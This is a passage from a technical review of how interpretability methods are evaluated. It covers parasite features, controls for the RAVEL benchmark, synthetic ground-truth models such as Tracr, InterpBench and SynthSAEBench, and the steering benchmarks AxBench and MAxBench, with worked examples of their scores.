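Restricting the map to linear functions is not enough, because there is an important difference between a rotation and a general linear map. In rotated coordinates, a swap reads the source's value along one direction and writes it along the same direction. A general invertible linear map can read along a direction u and write along a different direction v, provided that u · v = 1:

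h_new = h_base + v (u · (h_source − h_base))

In the earlier misleading example, with (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a rotation could move the second coordinate by at most 1. With u = (1, 0.5) and v = (0, 2), the swap gives (−1, 4), because it reads the concept from the first coordinate and writes it, doubled, into the second. A smaller second number for u allows an even larger v.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike Makelov and colleagues' dormant coordinate, the steering direction can be one the model uses all the time. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that if the inputs separate clearly enough along the first direction, some invertible linear map will make the combination pass every swap test. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

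To show this, they searched Pythia-1B for a feature that makes the verb plural if the subject is a woman, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. On held-out sentences, the swap had a strong effect in many layers, consistently stronger than with a rotation alone.

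The second case is one that researchers took seriously: the carried 1 in MIB's addition task, which rotations had failed to find in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible map succeeded. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional subspace it had found, the model still solved 98.8% of the sums, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left 99.12% on average. The feature could control the answer, but the model hardly needed it to add. (Models sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence, not proof.)

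They also mapped the subspace by moving prompts to points throughout it and recording the output. For subject-verb agreement, a genuine feature, singular prompts already lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. For the carry, sums with and without a carry are separated along one direction, but the output changes along the other. The same separation between sums could even be used to shift the answer by numbers other than 10, which we would not expect from any account of carrying.

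This last result suggests a control for RAVEL. One could train a continent feature with consistently wrong targets, so that a source city in Asia should make the model answer "Africa" and one in Africa, "Europe". Unlike continents assigned to each city at random, this false rule can generalize to new cities. If the method learns it almost as well as the true rule and passes on unseen cities, the method can connect an attribute to answers that the model does not connect it to. The true feature might still be genuine, but its score would no longer be good evidence of that. I expect attributes with few values to be the most vulnerable, because a map between 6 continents is easier to build than one between 158 countries.

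### Untrained models and random dictionaries

Running the same method on a model with random weights measures how much the method can achieve when the model has learned nothing. In the two-name task, one map gets a perfect score in both the trained and the untrained model, so its score in the trained model is not by itself evidence of what that model learned. The linear map scores much higher in the trained model than in the untrained one, which is a reason to trust it more.

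RAVEL's filter for correct answers would leave no prompts for this control, because an untrained model has learned no facts. The experimenter has to reuse the prompts that the trained model gets right and check whether a swap can still produce "Asia". Only the Cause score is useful here. An untrained model would fail the Iso questions whatever the method does, because it doesn't answer "French" even before a swap. That low Iso score would pull down an average of the two scores, which could make a method look safer than it is.

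Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a different control because a trained mask can choose from thousands of units. This control replaces the SAE's units with random ones and trains the mask in the same way. If the mask over random units does as well as the mask over the SAE's units, the score reflects the selection and not the SAE. The random subspace that Muratore and Mathis swapped in Gemma 2 2B is a weaker control, because they didn't train a mask on it.

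Another version trains an SAE on the vectors of an untrained model to test whether the features depend on anything the model has learned. Random units in a trained model are used to test whether the SAE's training has added anything. Researchers should state which of the two they used.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that an SAE could also produce misleading combinations, by merging a direction that separates inputs and one that steers outputs into a single unit. The effects of an SAE's parts need not add up to the effect of the whole, because its units are not perpendicular. Replacing the whole vector at the same token still gives a valid reference.

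### A minimal set of controls

For a trained subspace on RAVEL, four controls cover most of the problems: new entities, whole-vector replacement, false targets and an untrained model. Whole-vector replacement takes the least compute because it needs no training. False targets and an untrained model each require another training run with the same settings. Deleting the subspace is also useful when someone claims that the model needs the feature, and a control with random units is necessary for any SAE with a trained mask. The results of all these controls are reported with the score of an unedited run.

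| Control | Result that supports the feature | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Test on entities absent from training | The score stays about the same. | The score drops sharply: the method has memorized entities. |
| Replace the whole vector and compare Cause scores | The feature changes the target about as often as the whole vector, or less often. | The feature changes it more often: the training probably supplies part of the effect. If the whole vector does nothing, the feature is no evidence that the model uses this location. |
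| Train with consistently false targets | The method fails on new entities. | The method succeeds: it can connect the attribute to arbitrary answers, so success with the true answers proves little. |
| Train on a model with random weights | The Cause score is close to that of an unedited run. | The Cause score is high: the featurizer can produce the answers without learned knowledge. |
| Delete the subspace and compare with random subspaces of the same size | The model loses the attribute only when the feature is gone. | The model still answers correctly: the feature can control the answer, but the model may not need it, or may have a backup. |
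| Train the same mask over random units (SAEs only) | The SAE's units score clearly higher. | The scores are similar: the mask explains the result. |

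## Ground truth from generated sentences and constructed networks

Controls can make a feature more or less believable, but researchers can't check it against the right answer, because no one knows where a trained model stores a city's continent. RAVEL's facts also contain real-world correlations, such as between a city's country and its language. Experimenters can set these correlations if they generate the text, and can choose where each variable is stored if they build the network.

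### Sentences from a grammar

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generate sentences with a probabilistic context-free grammar. This is a set of rules that expand symbols like "sentence" into smaller symbols and finally into words, with a probability for each rule. The concepts are part of the symbols, so once the past tense, a fantasy setting and a negative sentiment are chosen, the rules produce only words that fit them. One result is "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land."

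Every sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). That makes 48 combinations. The training set has 382,459 sentences, and the test set has 1,007, about 21 for each combination.

In the main experiment, the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the featurizers' training text ranges from 0 to 1. The test sentences have no such correlation, so a unit that responds to a blend of the two concepts scores lower on them. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, stay fixed, so the experiment only shows how correlated text affects the featurizers, not how it would affect the language models.

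The appendix's example sampling rule keeps sentiment evenly distributed outside science and makes positive sentences more common within it. If "correlation" has its usual meaning, this rule can't produce the highest settings, 0.9 and 1.0. When a quarter of the sentences are about science and all of those are positive, the correlation is 0.58, and it can't exceed 0.82 whatever the share of science sentences. At the two highest settings, the training text presumably also contains fewer positive sentences from the other domains, which a method needs to tell the two concepts apart.

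### Scores based on correlation

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures whether each concept has a feature that tracks it:

MCC = average over concepts z of corr( f̂, z )

Here f̂ is the single feature that correlates most strongly with z in the training data, and the correlation in the formula is computed on the test data. Sentiment and domain have more than two values, so Mueller, Lee and colleagues make each value a separate yes-or-no variable and average over the values first.

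A low MCC can mean that a feature mixes several concepts, that a concept is spread over several features, or that the features have lost the concept altogether. A framework called DCI-ES has separate scores for these problems. It starts from a classifier that predicts each concept from all the features, and a matrix recording how much each feature contributes to each prediction. The contributions to a concept add up to 1. Suppose there are four features and two concepts:

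| | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

*Disentanglement* is about the rows. After dividing a row by its sum, one takes

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. Features 1, 2 and 4 each serve one concept and score 1. Feature 3 serves both equally, which gives 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0. The average is 0.75.

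*Completeness* applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. Three features contribute 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to tense. The entropy of these contributions is 1.5 bits, and the maximum for four features is 2 bits, so completeness is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Sentiment depends mostly on one feature and scores 0.59. In this example, most features are largely specific to one concept, but each concept depends on more than one feature.

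*Informativeness* is the accuracy of a classifier that uses all the features, and *explicitness* is higher when a simpler classifier is enough. Neither score requires separate features, so the toy network with the tilted axes would do well on both despite its mixed neurons. If all four scores are 1, each concept has its own feature, and one should be able to predict the effect of changing it.

### What the featurizers find

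Mueller, Lee and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the generated text, including ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs). Top-K SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and SSAEs learn from the difference between the vectors of two sentences. They also tested neurons, supervised probes and published SAEs that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

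Probes lead by a wide margin on the MCC until the correlation in the training data reaches about 0.9. Their scores are steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and drop sharply at about 0.9. SSAEs score lower but stay steady up to 1.0, as the theory behind them predicts. SAEs trained on ordinary text do about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, and they track the past tense much better. A large general data set can therefore make up for the lack of text written around the concepts.

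All the SAEs have high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. Each feature mostly tracks one concept, but each concept is spread over many features. For most of the SAEs, a classifier that uses about ten features does nearly as well as one that uses the full vector.

A concept is probably spread across more than ten units. In an SAE with 16,384 units, a concept shared equally by ten of them would still have a completeness of 0.76, because completeness measures spread relative to the number of units available. A low score therefore means that many more units contribute. Ten can still be enough for a classifier if dozens of others carry the same information. Changing only a few of these units may leave much of the concept in place.

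### Steering one feature

High disentanglement suggests that changing a tense feature should not affect sentiment. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues take the feature that best tracks a concept value and steer with it by fixing it at five times its highest activation in the training data. They then add back the SAE's reconstruction error and use a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much the log odds of each concept value change.

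They summarize the changes in two ratios. *Selectivity* asks whether a feature affects only its own concept:

selectivity = |change in the target value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

*Independence* measures whether a concept responds only to its own feature. It has the same numerator, but the sum is over the changes in the target value from steering the other concepts' features. The table gives the average and, in brackets, the highest score for any feature or concept.

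| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
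| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Some of the scores exceed 1 because the sum in the denominator leaves out the target's own change. A selectivity of 1 means that the feature changes its target as much as it changes all the values of the other concepts combined. The score has no upper limit, and it is undefined for a feature with no side effects because the denominator is zero.

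The number of terms in the denominator also varies by concept. The four concepts have eleven values in total, which gives nine terms for a tense feature but seven for a domain feature. A feature that moved everything equally would therefore score 0.11 for tense and 0.14 for domain. A selectivity of 0.29 is two to three times this baseline, and 0.84, the highest average in the table, is six to eight times the baseline.

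Steering pushes the target in the right direction, but usually with noticeable side effects. Stronger correlation in the SAE's training data doesn't consistently make these worse. In four of the six comparisons, average selectivity is higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1. The MCC also predicts the selectivity ranking poorly. SSAEs are among the best SAEs at tracking concepts, but with weakly correlated training data, their selectivity in Pythia is no better than that of the ReLU design.

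The mismatch is less surprising given that disentanglement depends on the SAE's encoder, which determines when a unit is active, while steering depends on the decoder, which determines the direction the unit adds to the vector. A unit can respond only to the past tense and still add a direction that also affects sentiment.

In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that the units that best detect a concept in the input almost never control it in the output. Mueller, Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with units chosen by their estimated effect on the probe. This made the changes much larger and slightly less selective, so a poor choice of unit doesn't explain the side effects.

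They did not try steering with a trained combination of units, which is what tests with a learned mask do. If a concept is spread over dozens of units, some combination might be much more selective than any single unit. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the common practice of steering with one unit than against SAEs as featurizers.

### Effects that add up but still spill over

The side effects do not seem to come from features interfering with each other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues steered two features separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The two agree almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation in the joint effect that the sum explains) between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. The researchers call features whose effects add up this way *disjoint*.

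Disjoint features can still be unselective. Suppose steering a tense feature raises the log odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering a sentiment feature raises the same two log odds by 0.5 and 3. If steering both features together raises them by 2.5 and 4, the effects add up exactly, even though each feature changes both concepts.

The effects of any two directions add up if the path from the edited vector to the probe is linear, because a linear function of a sum equals the sum of its values for each part. The high R² is therefore evidence that the path is close to linear for edits of this size, but it doesn't show that the features are well chosen. It is even less informative for SSAEs, because they work on the model's last layer, where the probe also reads its values. If the steering happens there, nothing non-linear lies between the edit and the probe, so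 the effects have to add up.

Two mechanisms can use separate parts of the network and still affect the same output, so using separate parts does not show that they are independent. Detecting this requires measuring the outputs.

The experiment has narrow limits. It covers four concepts in sentences from a small set of templates, and the probe may be unreliable for vectors that no sentence produces, such as those with a unit at five times its maximum. The probe also measures what the last layer contains and not what the model writes. In one sample, steering towards science turns Gemma's continuation of "Once upon a time" from a story about a box of pencils into one about a girl with a heart defect. The topic has clearly changed, and the mood may have changed with it, but the scores don't depend on this text. (Other benchmarks have a judge model rate what the steered model writes.)

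### Compiling a program into a transformer

Even when an experimenter controls the text, the mechanism of a trained language model is unknown. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) instead write the mechanism first. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations work on each token separately and become MLP layers. Others select tokens and average a value over them, as an attention head does. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to and including each position, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

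To compile the program, Tracr lists its variables and the values each can take, translates every operation into an MLP or attention block, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It then gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and fills in the weight matrices. The example needs only 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one holds the marks for "x", and one holds the fraction. (*ALTA*, a later compiler that builds on these ideas, can also express loops.)

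In such a model, an experimenter can compare a method's feature directly with the coordinate that holds the variable, instead of inferring the feature's quality from the model's answers. This comparison reveals a misleading direction even when that direction produces the right output. If the method finds nothing, the experimenter can rule out that the model lacks the variable.

However, the test is too easy in one respect, because each variable in the example has its own neuron. A mask over neurons therefore starts with the ideal coordinates, and learning a rotation has no advantage. In trained models, by contrast, learned subspaces outperform neurons on RAVEL. Most of a compiled model's weights are also zero. Researchers who tune a method on compiled models might fit it to properties that no trained model has.

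Lindner and colleagues can make the models less tidy by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They train a single projection matrix to preserve the outputs and the intermediate results, and keep all the other weights fixed. Compression removes unneeded variables and makes less important ones overlap, which is called *superposition*. The projection matrix still records the direction of each variable, so the ground truth remains known, but components that were entirely zero before compression stay zero.

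### Training a network to follow a known mechanism

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the compiled programs but train new networks to carry them out. They assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP in the new network. During training, they make the same interchange intervention in the program and the network, replacing the result of a step in one and the output of the corresponding component in the other. The loss penalizes the network when its answer differs from the program's.

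This procedure, interchange intervention training, has a loophole. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components, A + B − C, where only A has a counterpart in the program. If A computes 3x + 2 while B and C both compute x, the network is always right because B and C cancel out. It also passes every swap of A. With 1 as the base input and 4 as the source, swapping A gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as it should. But swapping B alone changes the answer from 5 to 8, although B should have no effect.

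Gupta and colleagues use a stricter version that closes the loophole by also swapping components outside the mechanism and penalizing any change in the answer. The two penalties resemble the Cause and Iso terms in the loss for MDAS. But MDAS searches for a feature in a fixed network, while this method fixes the location and trains the network until that location is correct.

The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on the two-name task. Gupta and colleagues trained the main models until they passed every swap of both kinds on the validation data. Their weights resemble those of ordinarily trained networks much more than compiled weights do.

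Because Gupta and colleagues knew the true mechanism, they could score methods that search for circuits. Their score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. On 16 of the models, a method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat one that learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had not shown which method was better.

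Some of the ranking may come from how the networks were made. A fast method that estimates effects from gradients did poorly, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models are unusually small, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. The method might do better on ordinary models just because their gradients are larger. The ground truth also depends on the type of intervention. When the experimenters replaced activations with averages, only the components of the circuit mattered, but when they replaced them with zeros, some components outside the circuit mattered too.

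The biggest gap for RAVEL's question is that InterpBench specifies which head or MLP carries out a step, but not which direction in a vector holds the result. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because each model does only one small task and has too few concepts. They suggest subspaces as a next step, which would make it possible to test DAS. A network trained to keep country and language in two known subspaces would be especially useful, because if DAS failed to separate them there, its failure on Llama 2 would be weak evidence that Llama 2 entangles them.

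### Vectors with known directions

SAEs need thousands of concepts, and it is easier to generate their vectors directly than to build a network that produces them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the plain sum of the linear representation hypothesis as a recipe:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction of length 1, each c is the strength of that concept in the current example (usually zero), and b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, so they have to overlap. About 34 concepts are active at a time. Most concepts belong to trees, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A concept in a tree can be active only if the one above it is, and at most one branch can be active at a time. Some concepts are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together.

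Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the SAE only the finished vectors, then match its units with the true directions and report the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. They call this average the MCC too, but it compares directions, while the MCC for the generated sentences compares activations with labels. They also calculate an F1 score, which combines the share of a unit's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences that the unit detects.

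The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reaches an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes on the same vectors average 0.974. Matching pursuit, a design that picks its active units one after another, reconstructs the vectors best but recovers the concepts poorly. When the directions overlap more, its reconstructions improve but its units get worse. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't reliably show that an SAE has found the right features.

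Nonlinear concepts could explain an SAE's poor performance on a language model, but they can't explain it here, because these concepts are linear by design. However, the SAEs have only 4,096 units for four times as many concepts, so they can reduce their error by blending several concepts into one unit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because, they argue, SAEs for language models are also too small for all the concepts.

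The results are much worse in a second synthetic test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gives the SAEs exactly the right number of units. Three designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, explain 67% to 73% of the variance but recover almost none of the directions. A Top-K SAE recovers nearly all of them in one version of the data.

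The number of dimensions may explain much of the difference for Matryoshka SAEs. In n dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.10 for 100 dimensions and 0.036 for 768. If all active concepts are equally strong, the others add noise of about √19 × 0.10 = 0.44 to the reading of one concept in the smaller test and about √33 × 0.036 = 0.21 in the larger one. The same design can look good or useless depending on how crowded the test's builder makes the space. No one knows how crowded it should be to match a language model, since that would require knowing how many concepts the model has.

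### Testing the tests themselves

Researchers can also use known directions to test whether a benchmark gives better SAEs higher scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic vectors, ranked them by how well they recovered the true directions, and checked whether scores modelled on those in *SAEBench* gave the same ranking. He also included a perfect SAE built from the true directions.

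Classifiers restricted to a few units passed this check reasonably well, but the two *SAEBench* tests that set units to zero did not. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting, and spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the experimenter removed 500 units, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. The agreement between the synthetic and real results makes the case against these tests more convincing, especially because the second test's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the synthetic data.

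RAVEL can't take this exam, because it needs a language model that finishes a prompt and the synthetic vectors have none. Chanin could only check whether its scores are stable. He ran the *SAEBench* version five times on one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with different random seeds:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
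| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |

The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso. If the two varied independently, its standard deviation would be at least 0.0095, about ten times the measured value. Iso must therefore have fallen by almost exactly as much as Cause rose. The trained mask probably ends up at a different point on the trade-off in each run, changing the target more often in some runs and protecting the other attributes better in others. The average doesn't show this variation, and a difference of 0.05 in Cause between two SAEs may be due to this variation alone.

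Retraining the SAE adds more variation. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Disentangle, RAVEL's combined score, was one of only seven scores out of 34 that could distinguish the four designs with any confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On Cause, a different design scored highest in each of the three rounds. Disentangle is thus among the more consistent scores in the suite, but testing whether a higher score means a more accurate feature would require a language model with known features.

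### Facts, sentences and constructions compared

The more an experimenter knows about the mechanism, the less the test resembles a real language model, so failures on constructed networks are more informative than successes. A success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. A method that can't find a variable in a small, simple network is unlikely to find it in a large one, unless the construction itself causes the failure, as the small gradients in InterpBench might.

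| Source of ground truth | What is known | What is not known | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about real entities (RAVEL) | The right answer after each swap | Where the model stores an attribute, and whether it stores it separately | Trained language models and real facts |
| Sentences from a grammar | Every concept in each sentence, and how strongly the concepts correlate | As for RAVEL | Trained language models, but narrow text |
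| Compiled programs (Tracr) | The program and the coordinates of each variable | Whether trained models work in a similar way | Low: most weights are zero, and each variable has its own space |
| Networks trained to follow a program (InterpBench) | The program and the component that carries out each step | The directions inside each component | Natural-looking weights, but one small task per network |
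| Synthetic vectors (*SynthSAEBench*) | Every direction and when it is active | How a model would use the vectors | Plausible statistics, but no language model |

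## Testing concepts with many values in free text

RAVEL tests one fact at a time by checking one predicted token, but people mostly use language models to write longer text. Each swap also copies coordinates from a real source prompt, so RAVEL only tests the points in a subspace that such prompts produce. If a subspace is supposed to represent animals, a swap could show that one point represents "lion", but not whether nearby points also represent animals or whether the subspace covers insects as well as mammals.

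### Steering scored by a judge model

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on ordinary generated text. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of published SAE units and collected 144 training examples for each, half of them expressing the concept. They then ran two tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. In the steering test, the experimenter edits the model's vectors while the model answers an ordinary instruction. Another language model then judges the answer, giving it 0, 1 or 2 points each for how well it expresses the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

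| Method | Detection (out of 1) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

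For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction about the concept, which the experimenter adds before the user's prompt. This method steers better than every edit to the hidden vectors. The probe detects concepts about as well as any method but steers worse than most, so a good detection score is little evidence that a method can steer. Detection is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914.

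The low scores for SAEs are partly due to how their units are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that when a supervised procedure selects and labels the units, SAEs come close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scores 0.615 in AxBench.

### Sampling from a shape

AxBench treats each concept as present or absent, and all its interpretability methods except SAEs learn a single direction. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) covers six concepts with many values. Animals, countries, vehicles and plants divide into categories, such as mammals and reptiles for animals, while days of the week and years have an order.

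For each value, such as "Egypt", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with it, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". Appapogu and colleagues remove the last word, record the hidden vector at the end of the remaining text, where the model should predict a country, and fit different shapes to the vectors. Gemma 3 1B's top prediction is right for only 46.5% of the animal sentences, so many of its vectors come from sentences where it predicts some other word.

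| Shape | Methods | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | Difference of means, ReFT-r1 | The origin |
| Subspace with an offset | PCA, factor analysis, two kinds of probe, differences between the means of every pair of values | The mean of the concept's vectors |
| Subspace spanned by several SAE directions | SAE | The origin |
| One cloud from a mixture of 9,000 | Mixture of factor analyzers | The cloud's own centre |
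| Curve | Spline fitting, for ordered concepts only | None: it runs through the mean of each value |

RAVEL's swaps don't need an offset because they start from a real vector and change some of its coordinates. A randomly chosen point has no such starting position, so the experimenter has to decide where to centre the samples. For a subspace, the sampled point is

s = Lz + b

where the columns of L are the subspace's directions, b is the offset, and z is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a curve, the experimenter picks a random position along it, which may lie between Monday and Tuesday.

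The experimenter then blends the point into the model's current vector h:

h_new = (1 − α)h + αs

The strength α shrinks with each new token, so the edit pushes the start of the answer towards the concept more strongly than the end. Appapogu and colleagues sample 30 points for each of five test prompts, which gives 150 answers. If the shape is right, the answers should all involve animals and cover many kinds of them.

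### Measuring coverage

Appapogu and colleagues call these two requirements *exclusivity* and *completeness*. They measure exclusivity with a concept score like the one in AxBench. For completeness they introduce a diversity score. A judge model lists every animal in the answers and assigns each one to a category, and the experimenter computes

D = −Σ p log p / log Z

once for the animals and once for the categories. Here p is an animal's or a category's share of all the mentions. Z is the number of categories plus one for "other", or, for single animals, the number of answers (150). For days of the week it is 7. The diversity score is the sum of the two values, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Days and years have no categories, so their single value counts twice.

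Suppose each of the 150 answers mentions one animal, and the mentions are spread evenly over 30 animals in six categories. The value for animals is log 30 / log 150 = 0.68 and the value for categories is log 6 / log 7 = 0.92, for a total of 1.60. If the answers mention only five mammals, equally often, the total is 0.32 + 0 = 0.32.

Answers without an animal don't affect the diversity score. If only 12 of the 150 answers mention one, but each time a different one and two from each category, diversity is still 0.50 + 0.92 = 1.42. The concept score would be 0.16, which reveals the failure. The final score therefore combines concept (C), fluency (F), instruction-following (I) and diversity (D) in a harmonic mean:

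MAxBench score = 4 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/I + 1/D)

Even with full marks for fluency and instruction-following, the method in this example would score only 0.50 out of 2.

### Results on four models

The table gives MAxBench scores averaged over the concepts. It leaves out the curve, which Appapogu and colleagues report only for days of the week.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
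|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Differences between pairs of means, with offset | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Factor analysis, with offset | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| PCA, with offset | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Linear probe, with offset | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SAE directions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
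| Difference of means, one direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Random points around the mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Prompting scores best on every model except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, which often ignores the instruction to talk about the concept (concept score 0.67). Gemma 3 27B almost always follows it (1.99). Prompting also produces more varied answers than any other method on Gemma 3 27B and Llama, so its higher scores there don't come from repeating one obvious animal.

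Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't capture concepts like these well. But their single directions also lack an offset, so the results support only the narrower claim that a single direction without an offset doesn't capture them well. Subspaces with an offset score roughly the same from 1 to 16 dimensions, so one direction through the concept's mean seems to do nearly as well as sixteen.

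The sampling rule also disadvantages lines through the origin. A normal distribution centred on zero produces negative numbers half the time, and a negative multiple of the "animal" direction points away from animals. If half the samples push the wrong way, concept scores should be at most about 1 out of 2. The two single-direction methods and the SAE all stay below 1 on all four models, which fits this explanation. Sampling only positive multiples would be a fairer test of these methods.

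On days of the week, the curve with data for all seven days scores 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, higher than every other method, including prompting (1.87) and the best subspace (1.84). It scores lower than the subspaces in Llama (1.71 against 1.81) and is level with them in Qwen (1.73 against 1.72). But the other methods lacked data for some days. When the curve also lacks some days, it ties with the best subspace in Gemma 3 27B and scores lower in the other two models. These results therefore don't show that the model stores days along a curve.

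### How much the learned directions add

The last row of the table uses random points scattered in every direction around the concept's mean. This baseline has the same centre as the subspaces but uses none of their learned directions.

On Gemma 3 1B, it scores 1.39, compared with 1.54 to 1.59 for the subspaces. The learned directions add at most 0.20, and the choice of centre accounts for most of the score. The subspaces score so similarly because they share a centre and differ only in their directions. A ranking of these methods on this model is therefore weak evidence of which one finds the best directions.

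However, MAxBench's order of averaging makes the baseline look better. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's scores and then averages the results, whereas MAxBench averages each type of score across answers first and then takes the harmonic mean. Suppose half the answers express the concept perfectly and half not at all, and all are fluent and on topic. AxBench's method gives 1.0, while MAxBench's gives 1.5, the harmonic mean of an average concept score of 1 and two other averages of 2. When Appapogu and colleagues apply AxBench's score to the same outputs, the random points get 0.84 and the best subspace gets 1.22, a gap of 0.38. The learned directions therefore matter more than one would conclude from the MAxBench scores, even on this model.

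On the other three models, the random points do badly, but for different reasons. In Qwen, their fluency score is only 0.27, so they mostly ruin the text. In Gemma 3 27B, the text remains fairly fluent (1.62) but rarely mentions the concept (0.36). Learned directions are clearly better than random ones, but we can't tell from this comparison whether they lead to different animals or just do less damage. The result also depends on the amount of random noise, which Appapogu and colleagues don't report for this baseline. Blending in the mean with no noise would show how much the directions add to the centre.

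The centre could also explain some of the apparent generalization. Appapogu and colleagues fit each method ten times, leaving out single values or an entire category each time. On Gemma 3 1B, factor analysis leads to an average of 72 mentions of animals absent from its training data, compared with 6 for ReFT-r1. This rules out simple memorization of the list. But if the centre represents something like "an animal comes next", the model could supply the new animals itself, even if the subspace doesn't have a point for each one.

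### Exclusivity is not isolation

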